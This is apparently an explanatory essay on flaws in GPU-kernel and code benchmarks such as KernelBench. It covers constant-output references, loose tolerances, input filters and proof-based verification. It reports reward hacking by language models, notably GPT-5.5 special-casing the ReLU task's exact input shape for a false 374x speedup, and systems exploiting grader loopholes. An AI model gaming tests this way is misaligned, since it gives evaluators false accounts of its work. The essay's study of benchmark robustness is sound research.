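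The output is 128 zeros for all finite inputs and weights. Every step is a legal operation, and the output would depend on the input if step 2 left more than one column. For example, changing a single setting would make step 2 take the maximum of each column instead of each row. That would leave one row of 1,024 entries, and step 3 would subtract their mean without reducing every entry to zero for every input.

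The comments in the source code describe an output of 128 rows and 1,024 columns, so the author probably intended something else. If the comments count as part of the specification, the reference is defective as well as degenerate, because its output has the wrong shape.

### Problems 83 and 23

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the steps of problem 83. A convolution combines neighbouring values in a three-dimensional block of numbers, and a normalisation step rescales the results. The program then takes the minimum of each number and 0, and clamps the result to the range from 0 to 1, which turns anything below 0 into 0.

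Together, the minimum and the clamp turn every value into 0. A value of 0.7 becomes 0 when the program takes the minimum, while a value of −0.4 is unchanged by the minimum but becomes 0 in the clamp. The final step, dropout, sets some entries to 0 at random and rescales the others, which leaves zeros unchanged. So the convolution and the normalisation cannot affect the output, whatever their weights.

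Problem 23 also starts with a convolution and a normalisation, then averages everything into one number per example. A program page in the same collection, Sakana AI's *optimized_shared_warp_reduction_base*, gives the source code. For each of 128 examples, the convolution produces 16 channels, each a block of 14 × 30 × 30 = 12,600 numbers. The normalisation, called GroupNorm, divides the channels into eight groups of two and treats each group separately. It converts every number x in a group to

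z = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε),

where μ and σ² are the group's mean and variance and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. It then returns γz + β, where each channel has its own scale γ and shift β.

The differences x − μ add up to zero in every group, so the z values do too. PyTorch initializes every scale to 1 and every shift to 0. With these settings, GroupNorm returns the z values unchanged, so its output averages 0 for every example, apart from rounding.

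Zhang and colleagues state that all three problems return zero whatever the input or the weights. This is true of problems 80 and 83. In problem 23, it is true of the convolution's weights but not of GroupNorm's own. Let a be the average of the z values in the first channel of a group. The average in the second channel must then be −a, because the two have to cancel out. After scaling and shifting, the average over the group is

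((γ₁ − γ₂)a + β₁ + β₂) / 2.

The part that depends on the input disappears only if the two scales are equal or a is 0. For instance, if the scales are 1 and 3, the shifts are 0, and a is 0.2, the group's average is −0.2.

| GroupNorm's scales and shifts | Output of problem 23 |
|---|---|
| All scales 1, all shifts 0 (PyTorch's starting values) | 0 |
| Equal scales within each group, any shifts | the average of the shifts |
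| Different scales within a group | depends on the input |

Training normally changes the scales, so the output of a trained version of this network would vary with the input. It might still vary very little on random inputs, because a is an average over 12,600 numbers and hardly changes from one random input to the next.

Sakana's version of problem 23 adds 0.02 to every shift, with a comment that this is to make sure the shift is not zero. The output is then 0.02 instead of 0, so a candidate that returns zeros now fails at the tolerance of 0.01, but the output still doesn't depend on the input. The program on Sakana's page averages the 16 shifts and copies the result 128 times, without performing a convolution or reading the input.

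### Speedups from returning zeros

An anonymous website has undated logs of a language model's attempts to speed up these three tasks. In each log, the final program does little more than fill a block of memory with zeros. The speedup was 51.92 on *2.23. 3D Convolution with Group Normalization Mean*, 4.26 on *2.80. GEMM Max-Reduce Mean-Subtraction GELU* and 21.03 on *2.83. 3D Convolution with Group Normalization and Post-Processing*.

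Zhang and colleagues report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also recognised all three constants and returned zeros directly. They give its speedups and the reference's running times. Dividing the running times by the speedups gives how long GPT-5.5's programs took.

| Problem | Speedup in the anonymous logs | GPT-5.5's speedup | Reference's time (ms) | Time to return zeros (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 51.92 | 71 | 1.54 | 0.022 |
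| 80 | 4.26 | 34 | 0.386 | 0.011 |
| 83 | 21.03 | 235 | 4.27 | 0.018 |

Returning zeros takes between 0.011 and 0.022 milliseconds, while the reference's time varies by a factor of eleven. The speedup therefore depends mostly on how long the reference takes, which probably also explains the two very different results for problem 80. In Sakana's listing, the fastest program for that task takes about 0.03 milliseconds and is 1.70 times as fast as PyTorch, so the reference took about 0.05 milliseconds there. Returning zeros in 0.011 milliseconds would have given a speedup of 4 or 5, close to the 4.26 in the log.

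The kind of average used determines how much three such tasks distort a benchmark's overall score. In an ordinary average over the 100 tasks of Level 2, GPT-5.5's three speedups alone would contribute 3.4 to the score. Zhang and colleagues use the geometric mean, which multiplies n speedups together and takes the nth root, so extreme values count for less.

They argue that the three tasks would dominate even this average, but their figures suggest a smaller effect. Without the three tasks, GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup on Level 2 is 0.85, so its programs are typically slower than PyTorch. Including the tasks raises the mean to about 0.98, which is still a serious error because it makes the programs look almost as fast as PyTorch.

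### METR's filters

In February 2025, METR's *Measuring Automated Kernel Engineering* described three filters for removing tasks like these. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, wanted to know how much AI agents could speed up GPU programs, and it reviewed KernelBench's tasks before using them. It removed a task if:

- all its outputs were between −0.01 and 0.01;
- its outputs varied too little between random seeds, the numbers that determine which random inputs a generator produces;
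- its outputs were too uniform along one of their dimensions, for example if every row was nearly the same.

METR applied the first filter because rounding errors are likely to dominate such small outputs. The range also matches the absolute tolerance of 0.01 that KernelBench used at the time, so a candidate that returned zeros would have passed all of these tasks. The seed filter guards against a candidate that stores an output from an earlier run and returns it. The uniformity filter removes tasks that are unrealistically easy to speed up, since a program can compute one part of the output and copy it.

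The original versions of problems 23, 80 and 83 fail all three filters. Sakana's version of problem 23 would pass the range filter, because its output of 0.02 is outside the range, but its outputs are still identical across seeds and examples. A range check alone can miss a constant output that isn't close to zero.

Together, the filters removed 45 of the 250 tasks in the first three levels. METR describes some whose output was constant for mathematical reasons, such as mean(softmax(x)). Softmax turns a list of n numbers into positive numbers that add up to 1, so their mean is always 1/n. Other tasks had constant outputs only because of the inputs. For example, relu(x − 2) replaces negative values of x − 2 with 0, so its output is always 0 when every x is between 0 and 1.

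In a third type, the output approached a constant as the inputs grew larger, as in tasks that average very many random values. METR repaired some of these by varying the spread of the inputs. It also changed recurrent networks that kept information between runs so that they received this information as an input.

For some other tasks, METR varied the network's weights between tests so that a stored output would no longer match. A candidate could still pass without doing the full computation, however. If a grader varied only the shifts in problem 23, for example, the output would change each time, but Sakana's program would still pass by averaging the shifts. To prevent this, the grader would also have to vary the scales within each group.

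METR also inspected the agents' programs by hand and discarded one that was implausibly fast. The program had probably reserved a block of memory that still contained the reference's output, and returned that output without computing anything. The filters would not have caught this, because the fault was in how the verifier handled memory, and the reference's output may have varied normally.

METR expected that some of the remaining tasks were still flawed. It also thought that better inputs or starting weights could repair many of the tasks it had removed.

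### Scores without the flawed tasks

Later in 2025, Sakana AI published its own study of the problem, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). It describes a system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a GPU program to make it faster. On the 200 tasks in Levels 1 and 2 of KernelBench, the system achieved an average speedup of 3.13x, far above an earlier result by a model trained for such tasks. Lange, Sun and colleagues then found that much of the gain came from loopholes in the benchmark. Some programs passed the checks with false speedups of 50x to 120x. Without the flawed tasks, the average fell to 1.49x.

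Lange and colleagues build on METR's review. The flaws they describe include outputs so small that rounding errors can dominate them, too little variation between seeds, and inefficient PyTorch references. An inefficient reference can be correct and produce outputs that vary normally with the input, but it makes any reasonable replacement look fast. The fall from 3.13 to 1.49 therefore reflects several flaws, and constant outputs account for an unknown part of it.

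A few tasks could explain most of the drop of 1.64. If 3.13 is an ordinary average over 200 tasks, three speedups of 100x would add 1.5 to it.

Wiedemann, Leboutet and colleagues (2026), in *KernelFoundry*, later filtered KernelBench to test their own optimisation system. Following METR and Lange and colleagues, they removed tasks that had inefficient references or were prone to reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the test's designers did not intend. They kept 80 tasks from Level 1, 31 from Level 2 (less than a third of that level) and none from Level 3, for a total of 111.

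They list Sakana's 1.49 as the ordinary average for this filtered set. If that is right, the 89 tasks that Lange and colleagues excluded had an average speedup of about 5.2, three and a half times the average for the tasks they kept.

Sakana's new benchmark, robust-kbench, replaces the flawed tasks with more realistic ones. It runs each task with several starting weights and input configurations, where KernelBench used only one of each. Varying the starting weights would help with problem 23 if it gave the two channels in a group different scales, but it would not help with problems 80 and 83, which return zero for all weights.

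Robust-kbench also tests the backward pass, the training step that calculates how a small change in each input or weight would affect the output. In problems 80 and 83, all these effects are zero, so a candidate could return zeros here too. In problem 23, the effect of changing a channel's scale is that channel's average z value divided by 16, which depends on the input. A sufficiently precise backward test could therefore detect a candidate that skips the convolution, even though the output is constant.

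Stricter comparison rules don't solve the problem either. Wiedemann and colleagues consider KernelBench's absolute tolerance of 0.01 too loose for small outputs, and instead require 99% of the output values to have a relative error below 1%. A candidate that returns exact zeros for problem 80 has no error, so it passes this test too.

### The constant-output detector

In July 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported the results of an automated search through all 250 programs in KernelBench. They wanted to find every reference whose output is mathematically guaranteed to be the same for every input, a narrower question than METR's or Sakana's.

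Their detector runs each reference with three random seeds under each of four input distributions. These are KernelBench's standard inputs and the same inputs multiplied by 3, by 0.01, and by -1. It flags a program only if the output is the same for all three seeds under every distribution. Only problems 23, 80 and 83 met this condition.

The detector flagged more programs when it used only the standard inputs. Most were untrained deep networks from Level 3 whose outputs were too small to distinguish from rounding errors. Each of these programs gave varying outputs under at least one of the other distributions, so Zhang and colleagues did not count them as constant.

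The same rule excludes programs like relu(x − 2). With inputs between 0 and 1, this function always returns 0, even if the inputs are multiplied by 0.01 or negated. But multiplying them by 3 gives values up to 3, so some outputs become positive and vary with the seed. METR's filters would remove such a task because it is useless with the inputs that KernelBench supplies, but the detector clears it because the function itself is not constant.

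| Study | Tasks removed | Reason for removal |
|---|---|---|
| METR, 2025 | 45 of 250 | outputs close to zero, nearly the same for every seed, or too uniform |
| Wiedemann and colleagues, 2026 | 89 of 200 in Levels 1 and 2; Level 3 not used | prone to reward hacking, or an inefficient reference |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026 | 3 of 250 | same output for three seeds under all four input distributions |

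The counts differ mainly because the studies measured different things. Three is the number of programs that no rescaling of the inputs would repair. The other 247 references may still be unsuitable for grading, because a grader uses only the inputs it has.

METR's example of mean(softmax(x)) is harder to reconcile with the detector's result. Its output is constant under all four distributions, so the detector should have flagged it if it was still in the benchmark. METR doesn't say which task the example came from. Zhang and colleagues mention that KernelBench's developers have released a revised version with larger inputs, so the two studies may not have examined the same programs.

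The detector changes the inputs but leaves GroupNorm's scales and shifts at their starting values of 1 and 0, so its result is not evidence that problem 23 returns zero for all weights.

Zhang and colleagues also test candidates on the four distributions, which catches many shortcuts that work only on the standard inputs. These tests cannot catch a candidate that returns zeros for problem 80, because zero is the right answer under all four distributions. They therefore removed the three tasks from the benchmark.

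### Whether returning zeros is cheating

In the log for problem 80, the model justified returning zeros by writing that the optimisation is not "cheating" because "it leverages inherent properties of the operations".

This view is reasonable because METR describes the task as writing a faster program with the same input-output behaviour, and a program that returns zeros does that. It is correct on every finite input, including those that no test covers. Compilers make similar simplifications, replacing a calculation with its result when they can work it out in advance. A grader that rejected the program would be rejecting a correct candidate.

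Researchers generally accept algebraic simplification in less extreme cases. *CUDA-L1* (2025), which describes a system trained by reinforcement learning to speed up GPU code, presents one such simplification as a success. The reference for Level 1's problem 12 takes a list A of N numbers and a table B with N rows and M columns. It builds an N × N matrix with the numbers from A on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, then multiplies this matrix by B. Multiplying each row of B by the corresponding number in A gives the same result with N × M multiplications instead of N × N × M. This change made the program 64 times as fast.

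Zhang and colleagues take a similar position. They listed algebraic simplification as a valid technique when they instructed two language models to look for illegitimate shortcuts in fast programs. They describe the three constant outputs as a fault in the benchmark's tasks, not in the programs that models wrote for them. They also kept three other Level 2 tasks, problems 18, 42 and 44, whose outputs do depend on the input but where simplification gave the best models speedups of more than 10x. In problem 44, for example, the reference averages over an area that an earlier step has already reduced to a single point.

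Lange and colleagues are stricter and count eliminating redundant operations as a form of cheating, alongside tailoring a program to particular inputs and relying on assumptions about the weights that don't hold in general. They are concerned with what a benchmark result shows about practical use. An engineer can learn nothing from a speedup of 34 on problem 80 about how well the model would speed up a network that does something useful.

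The passing program also doesn't show how the model arrived at it. A model that worked through the four steps would get the same verdict as one that returned zeros because it couldn't write the program. The log shows that at least one model did the derivation, but the grader compares only outputs, so the explanation doesn't affect the verdict.

In practice, someone who asks for a faster version of problem 80 has probably made a mistake in the original. Before delivering a faster version, a good engineer would point out that the program always returns zero. KernelBench cannot reward this, because it scores only matching outputs and running time.

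Much of the disagreement comes from confusing whether a program is correct with whether its task is a good test. Returning zeros is a correct answer to problems 80 and 83 as written, so it is hard to call it cheating. But these tasks are poor tests of the ability to write GPU programs, and their speedups don't belong in an average meant to measure that ability. Removing them, as Zhang and colleagues did, keeps their speedups out of the average without marking correct programs as wrong.

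Problem 23 is less clear-cut. The anonymous log includes the model's note that its program was correct only with GroupNorm's default shift, and the program has no input for any other value. Its outputs match those of the network that KernelBench tests, but they would be wrong if someone loaded trained weights with different scales or shifts. Whether this is acceptable depends on whether the task is to replace the network in general or only in its starting state, and matching outputs from the starting state can't show which was intended.

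Even when a simplification is clearly legitimate, the speedup may not measure the intended skill. In *CUDA-L1*'s example, the replacement is a single line of ordinary PyTorch, so the 64-fold speedup required no new GPU program. Its output still depends on every number in A and B, so a candidate that returned a constant would fail. The constant-output detector finds tasks that a program can pass without doing any work, but finding tasks that it can pass without the intended skill requires other checks. This matters more when the speedup is also used as a training reward, because the largest rewards may then go to the tasks that require the least work.

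## 2025 and 2026: what random inputs and tolerances fail to distinguish

A reference program can be correct and produce varied outputs but still be a poor basis for grading. A wrong candidate can pass if the inputs never reach the part of a function that distinguishes it from a simpler one, or if the tolerance is larger than the outputs.

The function ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0, is a simple example. KernelBench's standard inputs lie between 0 and 1, where ReLU returns its input unchanged. A candidate that just returns its input therefore matches the reference exactly, and testing it on more inputs from this range doesn't reveal the error.

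Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 had exploited this. Its program checks whether the input has 4,096 rows and 393,216 columns, the size used in KernelBench's ReLU task. If so, it returns the input unchanged, and otherwise it computes ReLU properly. The measured speedup was 374x, the highest in their study.

They consider this deliberate, and the program's structure supports that view. An oversight about negative numbers would not explain why the program includes a correct version for other sizes. Unlike returning zeros for problem 80, the shortcut is wrong on legal inputs, since it leaves −1 unchanged instead of turning it into 0.

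Negative inputs alone would be no better. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, recommend generating inputs that affect the output, and note that random negative numbers are useless for testing ReLU. ReLU returns 0 for all of them, so a candidate that always returns zeros would pass. A grader needs inputs of both signs to catch both this candidate and one that returns its input unchanged.

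### Four input distributions

Zhang and colleagues test candidates on the four input distributions they used to find constant references. A candidate must pass on all four, but they measure its speed only on the standard inputs.

| Inputs | Usual range | Errors the test is meant to expose |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0 to 1 | ordinary mistakes |
| Multiplied by 3 | 0 to 3 | numbers that grow too large, and rounding errors that build up |
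| Multiplied by 0.01 | 0 to 0.01 | numbers that round to zero, and division by a tiny variance |
| Multiplied by −1 | −1 to 0 | shortcuts that work only for positive numbers |

The negated inputs exposed the most failures, including the ReLU shortcut. The other two sets also exposed accidental bugs. In problem 37 of Level 2, GPT-5.5 computed a variance as the mean of the squares minus the square of the mean. This formula is algebraically correct, but when the two terms are nearly equal, subtracting them can leave mostly rounding error. The program's error was below 0.0001 on the standard inputs, 0.236 on inputs three times as large, and 0.089 on inputs a hundredth of the size.

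The four sets still leave a gap for ReLU, because all the inputs in each set have the same sign. A program could check the sign of the first number, return either the whole input or all zeros, and pass every test. Inputs with mixed signs would expose it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a model could anticipate their fixed changes, and suggest having a language model read each candidate and write inputs aimed at its likely weaknesses.

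### The effect on scores

Zhang and colleagues also changed how they measured speed by letting PyTorch use TF32, a mode in which NVIDIA's processors multiply matrices much faster by rounding their entries to about three significant digits. This makes the reference faster and every speedup smaller, but is unrelated to whether candidates are correct. Together, the two changes lowered GPT-5.5's geometric mean speedup over all levels from 1.43 to 0.88. The table shows the effect of each change separately for the first two levels.

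| Level | Change | Speedup before | Speedup after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Four input distributions | 1.37 | 1.17 |
| 1 | Faster PyTorch | 1.17 | 0.90 |
| 2 | Faster PyTorch | 1.67 | 0.88 |
| 2 | Four input distributions | 0.88 | 0.85 |

The extra inputs lowered the mean speedup by 15% in Level 1 and by 3% in Level 2. Level 1 contains the single operations, such as ReLU, where shortcuts are easiest. A 374-fold speedup on one task raises a geometric mean over 100 tasks by about 6%. If GPT-5.5's next-best ReLU program was about as fast as PyTorch, this shortcut accounts for more than a third of the drop in Level 1.

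For 35 of the 250 tasks, 26 of them in Level 1, at least one of seven models wrote a program that passed the standard test but failed a test with the extra inputs. Any single model had such programs on at most 35 tasks, and a failed program often made little difference because each model had five attempts per task. GPT-5.5 still solved 99% of the Level 1 tasks.

### Programs that passed all four tests

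After both changes, 453 programs were still faster than PyTorch. Zhang and colleagues used two language models to look for illegitimate shortcuts. Both models flagged the same six of these programs, and a manual review found real shortcuts in four of them.

One of the four, by the model Kimi K2.6, computes a loss (a measure of prediction error) from a 32,768-by-32,768 table of predictions and a list that gives a target of 1 or −1 for each column. The reference multiplies each prediction by its column's target, but Kimi's program looks up the target by row number instead. Both programs then average about a billion entries. Because the predictions are random and both programs use the same list of targets, the averages typically differ by only about 0.00001 on the standard inputs, well within the tolerance of 0.001. A table with different values in each column, or a much smaller one, would reveal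 the mistake.

Another of the four is probably not a shortcut. GPT-5.5's program for a running product stops multiplying once the product has rounded to exactly zero, and leaves the remaining entries at zero. This is correct for finite inputs, because all later products would be zero too.

The running-product task is nonetheless a weak test. With inputs between 0 and 1, the product reaches zero within about the first 150 of the 32,768 columns, so more than 99% of the expected output is zero. Multiplying the inputs by 3 makes the product exceed the largest number the format can hold. Zhang and colleagues dropped that combination because they exclude tests in which the reference returns an infinite or undefined result.

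### When zero is close enough

Even well-chosen inputs help little if the tolerance is too large. Softmax computes e^x for each number x in a list and divides each result by the sum of all the results, so its outputs add up to 1 and are smaller on average for longer lists.

Suppose a list has 16,384 random numbers, evenly distributed between 0 and 1. The values of e^x lie between 1 and 2.718 and average about 1.718, so their sum is about 28,150. Dividing each value by this sum gives outputs from about 0.000036 to 0.000097. A candidate that returns only zeros is therefore always off by less than 0.0001, and it passes an absolute tolerance of 0.001. A candidate that returns 0.0005 everywhere also passes, even though its outputs add up to about 8 instead of 1.

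In KernelBench's softmax task, each row has 393,216 numbers. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) prove in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels* that no correct output can exceed about 0.000007. The tolerance is 0.0001, so a program that fills the output with zeros passes. A program that skips half of the output positions also passed, as did one that stores every value one position too far to the right.

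They suggest that inputs between 0 and 10 would prevent zeros from passing, but at this row length they would not. For N inputs evenly distributed between 0 and a, the largest softmax output is about

a / (N(1 − e^(−a))).

With a = 10 and N = 393,216, the largest output is 0.000025, a quarter of the 0.0001 tolerance. To exceed the tolerance, the inputs would have to range up to about 39 or, with inputs between 0 and 1, the row would have to be shorter than about 16,000 numbers.

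The four distributions don't solve this either. On rows of 393,216 numbers, tripling the inputs raises the largest output to about 0.000008, well below the tolerance of 0.001 that Zhang and colleagues use. METR's filter for outputs close to zero would exclude the task.

### Relative and scaled error

Relative error is the difference between the candidate's output and the correct output, divided by the size of the correct output. A candidate that returns zeros has a relative error of 100% wherever the correct output isn't zero, so it fails any reasonable limit. Wiedemann and colleagues' relative-error rule would therefore reject the all-zero softmax, even though it accepts zeros for problem 80.

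Relative error has the opposite weakness when a correct output is close to zero. If the right answer is 0.0000001 and rounding turns it into 0.0000002, the relative error is 100%, although the difference may not matter. PyTorch's comparison function therefore allows for both kinds of error. It accepts a candidate's value c for a reference value r if

|c − r| ≤ atol + rtol × |r|,

where atol is the absolute tolerance and rtol the relative one. In the softmax task, both are 0.0001. Because r is tiny, the relative part adds almost nothing, and the absolute part is large enough to accept zeros.

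Scaled error is a compromise that divides every difference by the largest value in the reference's output. The all-zero softmax again has an error of 100%, while rounding errors in small values have little effect. But one very large value can hide serious errors in all the others.

The same tolerance of 0.0001 can also be too strict. Martínez and Sorensen submitted a textbook program for multiplying a matrix by a vector, and KernelBench rejected it because its output differed from PyTorch's by up to 53.5. The program adds about a million products from left to right, while PyTorch adds them in another order. When they used a more careful summation method to reduce the rounding errors, the maximum difference fell to about 0.03.

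They call 53.5 striking because the outputs are "of order one", but that estimate of the outputs' size seems to be wrong. With KernelBench's usual inputs, each product averages 0.25, so the sum of roughly a million of them is about 262,000. At that size, neighbouring numbers in the standard 32-bit format are about 0.03 apart, which matches the difference that remained after the correction.

| Candidate | Correct output | Absolute error | Relative error | KernelBench allows | Verdict |
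|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax that returns zeros | at most 0.000007 | at most 0.000007 | 100% | 0.0001 | pass |
| Textbook matrix-vector product | about 262,000 | 53.5 | 0.02% | about 26 | fail |

Five matrix-multiplication programs written by language models failed because they used TF32 by default. They passed when Martínez and Sorensen switched to full precision or raised the tolerance to 0.001. Whether such a program is wrong depends on how much precision the task requires, which the reference's output alone doesn't show.

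Zhang and colleagues chose 0.001 because long sums can accumulate rounding errors of more than 0.0001. When they tried the stricter value, GPT-5.5's success rate in Level 1 fell from 99% to 83%, but its average speedup rose from 0.90 to 1.25, although its programs were no faster. The average covers only solved tasks, and the strict tolerance mainly removed tasks with long sums, where its programs were slow. A badly chosen tolerance can therefore make a model look both less accurate and faster.

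### Setting the tolerance by experiment

*KernelAudit* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each output. It runs the reference once in its normal precision and once in 64-bit precision, which has far smaller rounding errors, and uses the difference to estimate how much rounding affects the task. The absolute and relative tolerances are 4 times the 99th percentile of the absolute and relative differences, with minimums of 0.00000001 and 0.00001 respectively. If the relative tolerance would exceed 0.001, *KernelAudit* gives no verdict.

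If rounding errors in the long softmax are small enough for the minimum tolerances to apply, a candidate can be off by up to about 0.00000001 and still pass. The all-zero output fails because it is off by at least 0.0000015, about 150 times that limit. A task with large unavoidable rounding errors gets a larger tolerance.

Li and colleagues call the 64-bit run "a calibration reference rather than exact truth". It repeats the reference's calculation with less rounding, so if the reference uses the wrong formula, both runs make the same mistake. For the same reason, the method cannot repair a degenerate reference, and Li and colleagues give no passing verdict on tasks listed as having one.

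They compared six existing verifiers with their own audit. Each verifier rejected between 9 and 21 of the 172 candidates that passed the audit, a false-negative rate of 5% to 12%. Of the candidates that each verifier accepted and the audit could decide, 52% to 67% failed the audit. This second range does not estimate how often outputs are wrong in practice, because the audit also checks for forbidden library calls and manipulated timing, and some of the candidates were built to be faulty.

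### Untested shapes and memory layouts

Zhu and colleagues point out that KernelBench's random inputs vary in their values but not in their shapes or memory layouts. A shape is the number of rows, columns and so on, and a layout is how the numbers are arranged in memory. A table may be stored row by row, column by column, or as part of a larger table with unrelated numbers in between. PyTorch handles all of these layouts, but a candidate that assumes row-by-row storage reads the wrong numbers when the layout changes.

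Zhu and colleagues measured the effect by retesting programs from Sakana's *The AI CUDA Engineer*. They found that KernelBench had overestimated the share of correct programs by about 31 percentage points. This is much larger than the effect of the four distributions on GPT-5.5, but the studies tested different programs and used different definitions of "correct".

Zhang and colleagues deliberately keep the shapes fixed. They argue that writing a program for one size is a normal way to make it fast, because the compiler can then plan loops and memory in advance. One of GPT-5.5's programs always processes exactly 64 channels, as the task specifies, and is 2.2 times as fast as PyTorch. It would be wrong for a larger network, so someone who needs a general replacement should count it as wrong, but someone who will only run it at that size should not. The 31 points measure the overestimate for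 people who need a general replacement.

Changing the shape would not have exposed the ReLU shortcut either, because GPT-5.5's program computes ReLU correctly for every size except the original. It fails only if the shape stays the same and some values become negative.

### Nine planted bugs

In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) built a set of 24 programs, each known to be correct or defective, to find out which bugs a fixed test misses. Fifteen were correct, and Sarkar planted a mistake in each of the other nine, such as a missing square root or a wrong constant, following patterns reported in code by language models.

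The new verifier samples input shapes as well as values and compares each output with a 64-bit reference. Each program ran on 30 generated cases in each of two number formats. The verifier detected all nine faulty programs and accepted all fifteen correct ones.

One of the planted bugs appears only with some input shapes. GPU programs often process numbers in blocks and have to fill any unused places in the last block. For softmax the filler should be minus infinity, because e^(−∞) is 0 and adds nothing to the sum. The faulty program uses 0 instead, so each filler adds e^0 = 1. For a list of three zeros in a block of four, it divides by 4 instead of 3 and returns 0.25 instead of 0.333. With 256 numbers, there are no unused places to fill, so the output is correct.

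This program failed on 13 of 30 randomly chosen cases. It failed on none of 10 cases with regular sizes, but on 6 of 10 with boundary sizes, such as 1, 3 or 1,025. In a companion paper, *Test-Input Generation for Tensor Programs* (2026), Sarkar compared seven ways of choosing inputs on a slightly larger set. Boundary sizes alone found the most bugs and rejected no correct program.

Sarkar reports that an ordinary test with one fixed shape accepted all nine faulty programs, but that result is hard to apply to KernelBench. One of the nine omits the factor of one half from GELU, which doubles every output, so it returns 1.68 instead of 0.84 for an input of 1. Even KernelBench's older tolerance of 0.01 would reject that output, because it allows an error of less than 0.02 there. Sarkar doesn't give the fixed-shape test's tolerance. It must have been much looser, or the test's inputs must have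 produced tiny outputs.

The perfect result is also weaker than it looks because the set contains only nine bugs. A verifier that detected only 72% of such bugs would still find all nine about 5% of the time. The bugs are not a random sample of what language models write, and Sarkar states that the experiment measures which kinds of mistake a fixed test misses, not how common they are. A later run with 26 programs gave perfect results on five types of GPU, which suggests that the verdicts don't depend on the hardware, but that run added only one new bug.

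### Refactored programs

Fixed tests miss many errors outside GPU programming too. In *A Differential Fuzzing-Based Evaluation of Functional Equivalence in LLM-Generated Code Refactorings*, Dristi and Dwyer (2026) studied refactoring, which is rewriting a program without changing what it does. They asked six language models, including GPT-4o, to make the Python reference solutions of HumanEval and two similar benchmarks, MBPP and APPS, faster or simpler.

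They ran each rewritten program and its original on 1,000 or 2,000 generated inputs, and counted the two as equivalent only if every output matched. After removing programs that crashed or took too long, they had 3,538 to compare. Depending on the model, between 19% and 35% were not equivalent to the original.

| Benchmark | Tests per task | Non-equivalent programs | Of these, passed the benchmark's own tests |
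|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 7.7 | 333 | 69 (20.7%) |
| MBPP | 3.0 | 194 | 42 (21.6%) |
| APPS | 21.2 | 406 | 91 (22.4%) |

In total, 202 of the 933 non-equivalent programs, or about 22%, passed the existing tests. APPS has seven times as many tests per task as MBPP, but its tests missed a similar share. Dristi and Dwyer suspect that many of the APPS tests cover the same behaviour, though APPS programs are also longer and harder to test.

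The 22% is the share of changed programs that the tests missed, not the share of passing programs that are wrong. If all 2,605 programs that matched their originals also passed the tests, then 2,807 programs passed, and about 7% of those had changed behaviour.

Some of these changes may have been improvements, because some of HumanEval's reference solutions are defective. If a model adds the missing brackets to the date-checking function while simplifying it, the corrected program's output differs from the original's on valid dates such as 31 December, so the comparison classifies it as non-equivalent. HumanEval's own tests don't expose the bug, so the corrected program would also count as an error that those tests missed. This classification is fair if the task is to preserve behaviour exactly, but it would be wrong in a test of whether the function validates dates.

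### Proof instead of testing

Martínez and Sorensen conclude that testing is inadequate for GPU programs and that language models should supply a proof with each one. Their programs are written in Kuiper, a language whose code includes statements about what it computes. A separate program checks the proof of these statements before translating the code into CUDA.

Language-model agents, with human review, produced verified programs for all 100 tasks in Level 1. A proof that a program computes ReLU covers every input, so it rules out both the shortcut that returns the input unchanged and a program that behaves differently on a few secret inputs, which random testing would almost never find.

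For 14 of the tasks, the proof covers the exact output, including rounding. For the other 86, such as softmax and matrix multiplication, it shows that the formula is right but doesn't limit rounding errors. The textbook matrix-vector program, for example, has a correct formula but still failed KernelBench's test. Even with such a proof, someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable.

Someone also has to write down what the program is supposed to compute. In this project, the agents usually wrote that statement themselves, guided by the PyTorch reference. Martínez and Sorensen acknowledge that an agent's statement might not capture the intended calculation. They consider this a smaller problem than checking the code, because the statements are short and people can review them once and reuse them. That is an advantage, but a reviewer still has to notice any mistake the agent copied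 from the reference into the statement.

Other tools try to prove that two programs are equivalent. Such a proof is stronger than any number of random comparisons, but it only shows that a candidate agrees with the reference. For problem 80, such a tool would mark returning zeros as correct. For the median function with the two-element bug, it would accept only candidates that also return 7 for [3, 7].

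## 2026: existing software as the reference for ports and rebuilt programs

The references in HumanEval and KernelBench are short programs written for the benchmark. In 2026, several projects instead used software that people had relied on for years as references. A language model rebuilds the software, often as a port to another programming language, and a grader compares the new version with the old one.

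Existing software has usually been tested far more than a benchmark solution, but it still has bugs. Unlike with the median function, people may have come to depend on a strange answer that the program has given for twenty years, and a port that gives a better one may be useless to them.

### When odd behaviour is the requirement

Stored files are a common reason to keep odd behaviour. WFDB (WaveForm DataBase) is a file format and software package for medical signals such as electrocardiograms, and its oldest C functions date from 1983. *WFDB-x* (Sameni, 2026) describes how a WFDB file can contain a checksum for each signal, which lets a program detect damaged data. The C library adds up all the samples but keeps only 16 bits of the result, which can hold numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. If the samples add up to 40,000, the library stores 40,000 − 65,536 = −25,536.

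As a sum, −25,536 is wrong, but files written with the C library contain such numbers, so a port that computed 40,000 would report undamaged files as corrupted. Other WFDB software shortens the sum differently, so the same samples can get different checksums depending on which program wrote the file.

The need to reproduce old results is another reason to use existing software as the reference. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presents ReviveBench, a benchmark that includes ten tasks in which a model has to restore scientific software that no longer runs. One task is to restore a 2020-era version of QuPath, a program that detects cells in microscope images. A successful restoration finds 3,842 cells on the test slide, as the official release does. Even if the slide actually contains 3,900 cells, a researcher who wants to repeat an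 old analysis needs the program to find 3,842.

The case for correcting a program is strongest when the program silently loses or misreads data. If a WFDB file doesn't state its sampling rate, the C library assumes 250 samples per second, the rate of an early database, and gives no warning. For a recording with 500 samples per second, every interval looks twice as long as it was, and a heart rate of 80 beats per minute becomes 40.

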